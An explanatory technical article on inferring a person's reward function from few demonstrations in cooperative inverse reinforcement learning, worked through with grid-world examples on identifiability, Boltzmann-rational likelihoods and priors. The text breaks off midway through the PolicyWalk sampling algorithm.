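# Reward inference from limited demonstrations in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

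## Learning what a person wants inside a cooperative game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person but does not initially know what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what the people around it value. In the model, the person and the robot play a cooperative game in which both receive the same reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, so the robot has to infer this from the person's behaviour. Often the robot sees very little behaviour, perhaps only one or a few demonstrations of a task.

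### A room with a rug

The game takes place in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. A small grid world illustrates its parts. The world is a room of six squares, in two rows of three. A person stands on the lower left square, a white rug lies on the lower middle square, and a coffee machine stands on the lower right square. The upper row is bare floor.

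The squares are the *states*. On each square the person chooses an *action*, a step up, down, left or right. For each state and action, a transition function gives the probability of each next state. In this room every step succeeds, but on a slippery floor a step to the right might end somewhere else one time in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a coffee worth 10 now is worth 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if two steps away.

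A *policy* is a rule that names an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its *value* in a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there by following the policy. The *Q-value* of an action is nearly the same thing: the expected discounted reward from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value in any state. (These are the textbook definitions, as in Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.)

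Most of the work on learning from few demonstrations assumes that the reward is linear in known features. Each state s has a list of numbers φ(s), its *state features*, and the reward R(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ is the sum of these features, each multiplied by its weight in θ. The room needs only two features. The first is 1 on the coffee machine's square and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 on the rug and 0 elsewhere. A person with reward weights θ = (10, −2) likes coffee and mildly dislikes stepping on the rug.

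Linearity has a useful consequence. Take a trajectory, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and since θ is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum:

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) = Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)ᵀθ = (Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ))ᵀθ.

The bracket on the right holds the trajectory's *feature counts*, the discounted total of each feature along the way. So the return is just feature counts times θ. If the walk ends at the machine, the two sensible routes compare like this:

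| Route | Machine count | Rug count | Return if θ = (10, −2) | Return if θ = (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug, two steps | 0.81 | 0.90 | 6.30 | 7.20 |
| Around by the upper row, four steps | 0.66 | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

The first person goes around the rug and the second cuts across it. For a person with weights (10, −2), the optimal Q-value on the starting square is 6.56 for "up" and 6.30 for "right", so the value of the square under the optimal policy is 6.56. The optimal route changes at a rug weight of about −1.71.

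If a policy involves chance, its expected feature counts are averages over the trajectories it might produce, and its value is those counts times θ. Two policies with equal expected feature counts therefore have equal value, whatever θ is. This approach requires the person and robot to share the list of features beforehand. If the person also cares about noise but no feature measures it, no θ can express that preference. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real feature lists do miss things the demonstrator cared about.

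### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. The inputs are an MDP with its reward function removed and either a person's policy or a set of recorded trajectories. The task is to find the reward function that best explains the policy or trajectories.

Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem under the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Control theorists had already studied a very similar problem, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces to Kalman's 1964 work on "inverse optimal control". Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which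 a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for picking one of them. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents reward functions that nobody has to write by hand.

Russell argues for learning the reward instead of copying the behaviour because a reward function still applies after changes that make a policy fail, and Arora and Doshi repeat his argument. Suppose someone moves the rug to the upper middle square. A robot that has copied "up, right, right, down" now tramples the rug, while one that has learned θ = (10, −2) avoids it by walking straight along the bottom row.

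Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the idea of achieving value alignment by watching people, inferring their reward function and acting on it. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. For example, IRL can infer from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent objective of maximising reward *for the person*, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is.

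Their other, more serious objection is that IRL treats the observed behaviour as an efficient way to get the task done, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone making coffee as fast as possible while a robot watches will not open the cupboard with the spare filters or explain what happens to a pot left on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would do both, and the robot might ask what a button is for or make a bad pot under supervision. Standard IRL does not model any of this teaching or active learning. It assumes a *literal demonstrator*, who does the task well for its own sake and ignores what the robot learns.

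### The game

A CIRL game puts both of them inside the model. Formally it is a list of ingredients, most of them familiar from the MDP:

- a set of world states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- a transition function, which now depends on both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function that depends on the state, the two actions and the parameter θ;
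- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together, known to both players;
- a discount factor.

The game begins with a draw from the starting distribution. The person sees θ and the robot does not. In each round, both observe the current state and choose an action. Both receive the same reward, each sees the other's action, and the transition function produces the next state. The reward counts towards the robot's total, but the robot does not see it, since its policy takes only past states and actions as input. If the robot could see the reward, it could use it to learn about θ.

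In the room with the rug, the person has drawn θ = (10, −2). The person steps up, away from the direct route, while the robot stays where it is, and both receive zero reward for the round. People who mind the rug take that step more often than people who don't, so after observing it, the robot shifts some of its belief towards negative rug weights before the next round.

The person has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, even though the rules require neither, because both receive less reward when the robot doesn't know what the person wants. This is the main difference from earlier models of robot assistance, which treated the person as part of the environment and so could not represent an incentive to teach.

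Much of the recent literature calls the same model an *assistance game*. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) state it in a turn-based form, where the person moves first in each round and the robot sees that move before replying.

### Learning first, acting later

The most useful version of CIRL for learning from demonstrations is the *apprenticeship* form, a turn-based game with two phases. In the learning phase, the person and the robot take turns. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone, with no further supervision or evidence about θ. In the simplest such game, the robot watches one trajectory and is then deployed.

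Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The person's preference for paperclips is represented by a number θ between 0 and 1, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the person makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values in that range equally likely.

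The robot should act as if θ were equal to the average of its belief, 1/6. The paper proves this for the deployment phase in general, and the reason is easy to see when rewards are linear. A policy with expected feature counts μ has value μᵀθ, so its average value over the robot's belief is μᵀ times the average θ. Ranking policies by expected value is therefore the same as ranking them by their value at the average θ. At θ = 1/6, a batch of 90 staples is worth 75, the even mix is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

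The argument depends on the robot having nothing left to learn. During the learning phase, a robot that acted only on its mean reward estimate could overlook the value of an action that slightly lowers immediate reward but reveals information about what the person wants.

The usual measure of success is *regret*, the reward the robot would have collected had it known the true θ minus the reward it collects by acting on the θ it inferred, with both scored by the true θ. If the person's weights are (10, −2) and the robot infers (10, −1), it will cut across the rug and collect 6.30 instead of 6.56, for a regret of 0.26. If it infers (10, −50), its estimate is much further off, but its regret is zero because it still takes the right route. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring error in value for this kind of reason. The distance between two reward functions can be large even when acting on the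 wrong one loses no reward. Counting the states where two policies disagree can also mislead, since a disagreement in a single state can be the one that affects the reward.

### What the robot has to remember

The record of states and actions grows during the learning phase, but an optimal robot needs only the current state and its *posterior*, the probability distribution over θ that it holds after seeing the demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies that depends on the history only through these two things. Two histories that lead to the same state and posterior call for the same behaviour, so the robot doesn't need to store the full history. Together, the state and posterior are what statisticians call a *sufficient statistic*.

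The result holds because θ is the only private information in the game; both players see everything else. In cooperative games where each player keeps gathering private observations, each must reason about what the other may have seen, which makes the problem extremely hard in general. Here the only private information is fixed at the start, so the game reduces to a single-agent decision problem with partial information (a partially observable MDP). The number of hidden states is just the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. This reduces the complexity exponentially, but the problem is still hard to solve for all but small games.

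A person who wants to teach the robot also has to keep track of its current posterior. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulation, the person's optimal policy takes this posterior as an input, along with the state and θ.

To compute a posterior from the person's behaviour, the robot also needs a model of how the person picks actions. If the person makes two staples, the three-way rule puts θ between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6. But a literal demonstrator, who just maximises the value of the two items, makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, so a robot that assumes this kind of demonstrator gets a posterior mean of 1/4. In this example, the robot happens to make 90 staples under either posterior.

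The sufficiency theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that the two players can agree on their policies before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in practice because nobody can program the person. They also prove that the literal demonstrator's policy is in general not the person's best response to a robot that expects it, so a robot that assumes literal demonstrations gives people a reason to depart from that assumption.

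### Few demonstrations, and two kinds of doubt

A robot rarely has the unlimited data that would let it worry less about such assumptions, or at least check some of them. Ng and Russell called the case of a finite set of observed trajectories the more realistic one. In robotics, each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats varying the physical set-up as easier than obtaining a demonstration. At home, tasks are personal. Only the user can show the robot how to load this dishwasher or straighten this room, and data from thousands of other households would not reveal where this one keeps its cups. But users find demonstrations a burden, as *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) points out in arguing for other ways to teach.

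Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two sources of the robot's uncertainty. The set of demonstrations is limited, and several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many trajectories the robot sees.

When demonstrations are scarce, the robot can't easily tell a preference from a mistake. A person who walks straight across the rug once might prefer that route or might not have been paying attention. If the person goes around the rug on the next nine walks, the robot can be fairly sure the first was a mistake. A single trajectory also visits only some of the squares, so the robot has to guess what the person would do on the others. More demonstrations help with both problems.

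If the person never makes mistakes and the robot can watch them from every starting square for an unlimited time, it learns that the rug weight is below −1.71, if the coffee is worth 10. It still can't tell whether the weight is −2 or −200, because in this room both lead to the same step from every square. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this *experimental* unidentifiability and distinguishes it from a *representational* kind, which is mostly a matter of units. Doubling every weight doesn't change what an optimal person does in any environment, and neither does adding the same constant to every state's reward in a task without an end. The paper also puts a reward of zero everywhere in the representational group. This reward is consistent with anything a person might do, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

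Experimental unidentifiability can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes of a hundred squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. They tested a hundred random mazes. Even with the agent's full policy visible and the algorithm's settings tuned, the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

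A fallible person's demonstrations reveal more about the reward. If serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, as in the Boltzmann-rational model that most of this literature uses, then the frequency of steps onto the rug would eventually distinguish a reward of −2 from one of −200. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data from such a person. For any function Ψ of the state, one can add γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the person's choices stay the same. Another benefit of assuming that the reward is linear in a short list of features is that it rules out most of these altered rewards.

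Resolving this second kind of doubt requires a different environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, call such ambiguity structural and show that unlimited feedback of any type within one MDP cannot remove all of it. Villin and colleagues cite results showing that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to remove it. In the example, a second room where the way around takes eight steps would help a lot. There the detour is worth 4.30, so a person with a rug weight of −2 cuts across, which is worth 6.30 to them, while a person with a weight of −200 still goes around.

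Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on where the robot will work. Skalse and colleagues point out that if every reward function consistent with the demonstrations leads to the same outcome, there is no need to choose between them. A robot that stays in the first room can fetch coffee without knowing how much the person minds the rug. In the second room, a robot with a posterior spread evenly from −1.71 to −200 will act on a mean of about −100 and take the long way. If the true weight is −2, its regret is 2.0 on a walk worth 6.3, and a thousand more flawless demonstrations in the first room would not reduce it.

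## What a few demonstrations say about the reward weights

Suppose the person in the room with the rug never makes mistakes and steps up from the starting square. If the coffee is worth 10, the rug weight must be −1.71 or lower. This bound comes from comparing the action the person took with one they did not take. The same comparison works for any action in any state.

### Cutting up the space of weights

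Let μ(s,a) be the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Because return is feature counts times θ, the optimal Q-value of the action is θᵀμ(s,a). A person who never errs and takes a must find it at least as good as every alternative b, so

θᵀ(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

With two features, θ is a point in a plane, and the inequality restricts it to one side of a straight line through the origin. The allowed region is called a *half-space*, whatever the number of features. Each alternative action adds its own inequality, so one state-action pair in a world with four actions adds up to three.

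On the starting square, "up" has feature counts of (0.656, 0) and "right" has (0.81, 0.90). The difference is (−0.154, −0.90), so the step up implies that −0.154θ₁ − 0.90θ₂ ≥ 0, or θ₂ ≤ −0.171θ₁. "Left" and "down" lead into walls. If a step into a wall leaves the person in place, it only delays the coffee by one round, and the comparison gives θ₁ ≥ 0. The robot therefore learns from a single state-action pair that the person doesn't dislike coffee, and that the penalty for one step on the rug is at least 17% of the reward for a coffee.

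The weights left after the cuts from every state form the *behavioural equivalence class* of the policy, the set of all θ under which that policy is optimal. The class is a cone with its tip at the origin, because scaling θ by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot acting on any θ in the class has no regret in the same environment, as long as the resulting reward isn't constant.

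A single trajectory makes cuts only in the states it visits. The counts μ(s,a) in these cuts depend on what the person would do later, possibly on squares where the robot has never seen the person act. Brown and Niekum compute the cuts from the teacher's side, where the whole optimal policy is known. A robot that has seen one trajectory must allow for every way of completing the policy. Amin and Singh therefore count a reward as consistent with a trajectory if at least one optimal policy for that reward agrees with the trajectory on the states visited. The consistent rewards form a union of regions, one for each completion.

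### Three flawless walks

Brown and Niekum's example is a grid with the same shape as the room, two rows of three squares. The upper left square is the exit, where the walk ends. The upper middle square is grey, and the other five are white. One feature marks white squares and the other marks grey, so θ consists of a white weight and a grey weight. Every step succeeds, and γ is 0.9. The optimal policy leads to the exit and avoids the grey square.

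From the upper right square, the short way out crosses the grey and the long way runs along the bottom row. The person takes the long way, which visits five white squares. The short way visits a white, a grey and a white. The comparison is

(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) · white ≥ (1 + γ²) · white + γ · grey,

which simplifies to 2.539 · white ≥ grey. The white weight also can't be positive, since a person who enjoyed white squares would stay on them and never leave. These two constraints define the whole equivalence class.

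Suppose the walk begins in the lower middle square. The exit is two steps away, through either a white square or the grey one, and the person goes through the white. This shows only that grey's weight is no higher than white's and that neither is positive, which are the constraints Brown and Niekum report for their weaker demonstration. A walk from the lower left takes one step up to the exit. It shows that neither weight is positive, because a person who liked grey would have gone to stand on it, but it doesn't show whether the person prefers one colour to the other.

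The scale of θ makes no difference here, so the range of directions in which θ can still point is a fair measure of how much each trajectory leaves uncertain. Before any demonstration, this range is 360 degrees.

| Trajectory starts at | Constraints on θ | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Lower left | white ≤ 0, grey ≤ 0 | 90° |
| Lower middle | grey ≤ white ≤ 0 | 45° |
| Upper right | grey ≤ 2.539 · white, white ≤ 0 | 21.5° |

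The same person gives all three demonstrations, and all three are optimal, but some teach the robot more than others. If the true weights are −1 for white and −10 for grey, the robot could still believe after the trajectory from the lower middle that both weights are −1. Starting from the upper right with that belief, it would cross the grey square and collect −10.81 instead of the −4.10 from the long way, a regret of 6.71. After the trajectory from the upper right, no remaining θ makes the grey route better, so a person who wanted to teach the robot would start there.

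### What unlimited watching leaves open

More trajectories on this grid would not narrow the 21.5-degree range, and they can't reveal the length of θ. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the scale by convention, requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. This also excludes the all-zero reward, which satisfies every constraint because it lies on the boundary of every half-space.

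Amin and Singh add that no algorithm is guaranteed to recognise an indifferent person. Someone with no preferences may do anything, including what a coffee lover would do, so an algorithm that always identified indifference would misjudge some coffee lovers. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action the person never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones they do take, which rules out the all-zero reward.

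In a task without an end, demonstrations also can't show whether a constant c has been added to every state's reward, because this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. Amin and Singh remove the ambiguity by shifting and rescaling each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In the grid, where the walk can end, shifting the rewards can change which policy is best. A person with a white weight of −1 and a grey weight of −3 goes around the grey square to the exit. If 2 is added to both weights, white squares give positive reward and the person never leaves.

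Demonstrations constrain rewards away from the demonstrated path even less. Skalse and colleagues find that when the person acts optimally, the rewards of unvisited states are almost unconstrained. They only have to be low enough that leaving the path would not have given a higher return.

A person who sometimes errs takes every action occasionally, and this gives the robot more to work with. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what it still can't learn. With n states and k actions, a reward for every state and action is a table of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. In a room with six squares and four actions, the robot has 18 numbers from which to find 24. The six missing ones are the values of the states. For any value function v, exactly one reward function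 produces both v and the observed policy π:

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The last two terms are the potential that Skalse and colleagues found for a Boltzmann-rational person, with its sign reversed. The formula shows that nothing else is free. Cao and colleagues model the person slightly differently, as someone who trades some reward for randomness in their actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the gap is a property of the model, so a better estimator cannot close it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where the reward can also vary freely on events that the policy never produces.

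Linear features can remove the remaining ambiguity in the reward, and they do in the room with the rug. Take a potential Ψ that assigns a number to each square. Adding γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to a reward that depends only on the present square s gives another such reward only if Ψ is equal on all the squares the person could reach next from s. Every square in the room touches a wall, so these squares include s itself. Ψ must therefore be equal on neighbouring squares, and hence across the whole room. The added term is then the same constant on every square, and the two features can't express a nonzero constant because both are zero on bare floor. With unlimited trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational person whose β it knew, the robot could therefore work out θ = (10, −2) exactly.

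State features also help when the robot moves to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may also depend on the next state, the learned reward can be practically anything wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

For richer feature lists, demonstrations from a second environment may again be necessary. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under a second discount factor can also recover the reward, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether demonstrations from two environments identify the weights of a linear reward. The unknowns are the value of each state in each environment, plus the weights. The two observed policies supply linear equations in these unknowns, and the weights are identifiable if the system's rank equals the number of unknowns. Two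 versions of the rug room would have 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 unknowns and 48 equations.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue informally that we should expect some ambiguity because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. But the exact results assume unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a small data set holds. With only three or four trajectories, the robot needs to reason with probabilities.

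### Making room for mistakes

The half-space constraints assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Suppose the person steps up from the starting square on one day and steps right, onto the rug, on another. A perfect demonstrator would do both only if the two routes were equally good, so the robot must conclude that θ₂ is exactly −0.171θ₁. If one of the steps was a slip, this conclusion is wrong.

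The collapse can also make an algorithm underestimate the remaining uncertainty. Brown and Niekum (2019) found this in an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which measured uncertainty by the volume of the region left. Once the method had demonstrated two equally good actions from the same state, the region became flat and its volume zero. The method then stopped, although infinitely many weights remained possible and it had never demonstrated some important states.

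The usual remedy is to replace the cuts with a likelihood, as Ramachandran and Amir did in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They model a person who is more likely to choose an action the higher its optimal Q-value is:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)).

This is the *Boltzmann-rational* model. The sum runs over all actions available in s, and Q* depends on θ. With θ = (10, −2), stepping up from the starting square has the highest Q*. Stepping onto the rug is 0.26 lower, and walking into either of the two walls is 0.66 lower. With β = 1, a person steps up with probability 0.36, steps onto the rug with probability 0.27, and walks into each wall with probability 0.18. With β = 10, these probabilities become 0.93, 0.07 and about 0.001, so the person still sometimes steps onto the rug but almost never walks into a wall.

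Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise reward, not exploring, and that their policy doesn't change over time. Given θ, each state-action pair is then independent of the others, and the likelihood of a data set D is the product of the individual probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(a | s, θ).

Multiplying θ by 10 multiplies every Q-value by 10, which has the same effect on the probabilities as multiplying β by 10. The behaviour therefore depends only on the product βθ. Saying that a person has β = 5 is meaningless unless the scale of θ is fixed, for instance by making the absolute weights sum to 1.

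### Single turns or whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give probabilities to whole trajectories instead. If f(ζ) is the feature counts of trajectory ζ, their model for a world without chance is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θᵀf(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over all the trajectories the person could have taken. No β appears, because the scale of θ does its work. The formula follows from a principle for choosing among the many distributions whose average feature counts match the demonstrations: take the one with the highest entropy, which favours no trajectory more than the match requires. To fit θ, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than the model predicts and lowers the weight of any that is less common, until the two agree. In a world with chance, Ziebart and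 colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has little influence on behaviour.

The trajectory-level and action-level models can assign different probabilities to the same paths. Suppose three equally good paths connect two places, and at the first junction a driver can take either path 3 or a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. In the trajectory-level model, each path has probability 1/3. In the action-level model, the two options at the first junction have equal Q-values, so half the drivers take path 3 and the other half split evenly at the fork, giving paths 1 and 2 25% each. On the return trip, drivers reach the junctions in a different order, so the percentages can change. Ziebart and colleagues object that the most rewarding policy may not be the most probable one in the action-level model.

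They compared the models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, testing on 7,403 trips. The predicted path shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one under the trajectory-level model and 77.3% under the action-level model. The average log probability of a real path was −6.85 and −7.91 respectively, so a typical path was almost three times as probable under the trajectory-level model. The result favours that model for drivers who know their city, but it comes from a large data set, and the difference in predicted routes was small.

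The action-level model has a practical advantage when demonstrations are scarce because it can use partial ones, even state-action pairs that don't connect (Brown and Niekum, 2017). It also suits a person who decides at each corner, whereas the trajectory-level model suits one who plans the route before leaving. The two models coincide if the whole task is a single choice.

### Three routes and a lawn

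In a simple example, a person walks from a gate to a door by one of three routes, and the robot observes the whole trajectory as one demonstration. The features are the time saved and the amount of grass crossed. Their values are (2, 1) for route A, (1, 0) for route B and (0, 0) for route C. The robot starts with three equally likely candidates for θ. All three give time saved a weight of 1, and their weights on grass crossed are 0, −1 and −2.

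With β = 1, the returns and choice probabilities are:

| θ | Returns of A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| (1, −2) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

For example, P(B) in the first row is e¹/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72/11.11 = 0.245.

The person takes B. Since the prior is equal, the posterior is the column for B divided by its sum. The entries 0.245, 0.422 and 0.576 add up to 1.243, so the posterior is 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46. If the person takes B again, the robot squares the three entries and divides by the new sum, which gives 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58.

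Route B is worth 1 under every candidate, so only the denominators distinguish the candidates. A person who didn't mind grass would have found A much better, but this person didn't take it. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats the denominators as a single constant, which in this example would leave the robot's belief at one third for each candidate. Brown and Niekum write the denominators out in their 2017 paper. Because B is better than C by 1 under all three candidates, a walk along C would give the same posterior as a walk along B, and from either walk the robot learns only that the person avoided A.

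The parameter β determines how much the robot reads into a choice:

| β | After B once | After B twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.46 | 0.11, 0.31, 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.03, 0.34, 0.63 | 0.00, 0.22, 0.77 |
| without limit | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1/5, 4/5 |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random regardless of what they want, so even a thousand walks would leave the prior unchanged. As β goes to infinity, the posterior probability of any θ that makes another route strictly better goes to zero. Brown and Niekum (2019) prove that the action-level likelihood enforces the half-space constraints in this limit.

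### Why perfect rationality does not bring certainty

The robot is still uncertain even in the last row of the table. A perfect person takes B if it is at least as good as A, so the walk shows that the grass weight is −1 or lower, but not how much lower. Both (1, −1) and (1, −2) fit the walk, and (1, −200) would too.

The preference for (1, −2) comes from how the model treats ties. Under (1, −1), routes A and B are equally good, so the Boltzmann model assigns B a probability of one half, whereas under (1, −2) B is certain. The half-space alone would not distinguish the two candidates. If (1, −1) were replaced by (1, −1.5), there would be no tie, and any number of flawless walks along B would fail to distinguish it from (1, −2).

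An imperfect person's mistakes would eventually reveal more, but this can take a long time. With β = 1, someone whose grass weight is −5 takes A on about 1.3% of walks, and someone whose grass weight is −200 practically never does. It takes about 225 walks without an A to shift the odds by a factor of 20 towards −200. In the related setting where people compare pairs of trajectories, Skalse and colleagues caution that this kind of information about strength depends on the noise being Boltzmann, and that many other kinds of noise don't provide it.

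Assuming that the person chooses perfectly also makes the inference sensitive to a single mistake. If the person takes A once and B once, then in the limit of large β the robot becomes certain of (1, −1), because both choices are optimal only under those weights. At β = 1, the posterior is 0.35, 0.39 and 0.26, which is close to the prior. If the person takes C even once, every candidate is ruled out in the limit, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

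### The prior when data are few

The odds between two candidates start at the prior odds, and each demonstration multiplies them by the ratio of the candidates' likelihoods. At β = 1, one walk along B favours (1, −2) over (1, 0) by a factor of 0.576/0.245, or 2.35. If the robot initially considered (1, 0) ten times as likely as (1, −2), it would still favour (1, 0) by 4.2 to 1 after one such walk and by 1.8 to 1 after two. It would favour (1, −2) only after the third. When demonstrations are few and noisy, the prior therefore often determines which candidate the robot favours.

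Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the task. A uniform prior between two limits suits a robot with no other information. If most states probably matter little, they recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. For a planning task with a few goals, they propose a Beta distribution that concentrates on very high and very low rewards. They also prove that an algorithm from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when it is given a perfect demonstrator's complete policy. So a method that outputs a single reward function can have a prior built into it even if it isn't defined in terms of probability.

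More demonstrations will not remove the influence of the prior if the remaining candidate weights predict the same behaviour. After flawless demonstrations in the first rug room, a robot with a uniform prior on the rug weight down to −200 took the long way around in the second. With a Laplacian prior whose density falls by a factor of e for every 2 points away from zero, its posterior mean for the rug weight would be −3.71. The long way is worthwhile only if the weight is below about −4.2, so the robot would cut across the rug.

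## How the posterior is approximated

On the lawn, the robot had three candidates for θ, so it could find its posterior by adding three likelihoods and dividing by the total. When the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral:

P(θ | D) = P(θ) P(D | θ) / ∫ P(θ′) P(D | θ′) dθ′.

In general this integral has no closed form, even under a uniform prior. The difficulty comes from the optimal Q-values inside the likelihood. Let μ_π(s,a) be the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Then

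Q*(s,a) = max_π θᵀμ_π(s,a),

which is the largest of many dot products, one for each policy. In the room with the rug, going around is best while the rug weight is below −1.71 and cutting across is best above it, so Q* has a kink at that point. A larger world has a kink wherever the best policy changes. The likelihood puts these kinked functions into exponentials, divides by sums of them, and multiplies the results over all the demonstrations.

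Even the likelihood of one θ can be slow to compute, because finding Q* means solving the planning problem for that θ. In the lawn example, this took no work because the task was a single choice, and for a room of six squares it takes a computer an instant. But some tasks need a neural network to represent the Q-values, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training one can easily take hours. A method that tries thousands of rewards would have to repeat the training for each one.

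### A grid over the weights

The simplest approximation allows each weight only a few values. The robot lists every combination of values, solves the planning problem once for each, multiplies each combination's prior by its likelihood, and divides by the sum of these products. The resulting table of probabilities, like the one for the lawn, is exact for the listed combinations.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) did this for a simulated ground vehicle in a village with grass, mud and asphalt. Each terrain's weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 candidates. Ten terrains would need about a million candidates and twenty about a trillion, and each candidate has its own planning problem to solve. The grid stays small only when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. With a separate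 reward for every square, even the six-square room would have 4⁶ = 4,096 candidates.

A grid can also make the robot too certain. In the village, a person drove almost entirely on asphalt, and the posterior put almost all its probability on an asphalt weight of 1, the highest value on the grid. A higher value might have fitted better, but the grid didn't include one. In the rug room, suppose the coffee is worth 10 and the grid contains rug weights of 0, −1 and −2. One step up by a perfect demonstrator then leaves only −2, although every weight below −1.71 would explain the step.

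### PolicyWalk: propose, re-plan, accept or reject

Ramachandran and Amir avoid the integral by drawing samples from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random walk whose rules make it spend time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. The algorithm takes the demonstrations, a prior, a model of the environment and a step size:

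1. Start from a random reward function and plan for it, which gives an optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, one small step away.
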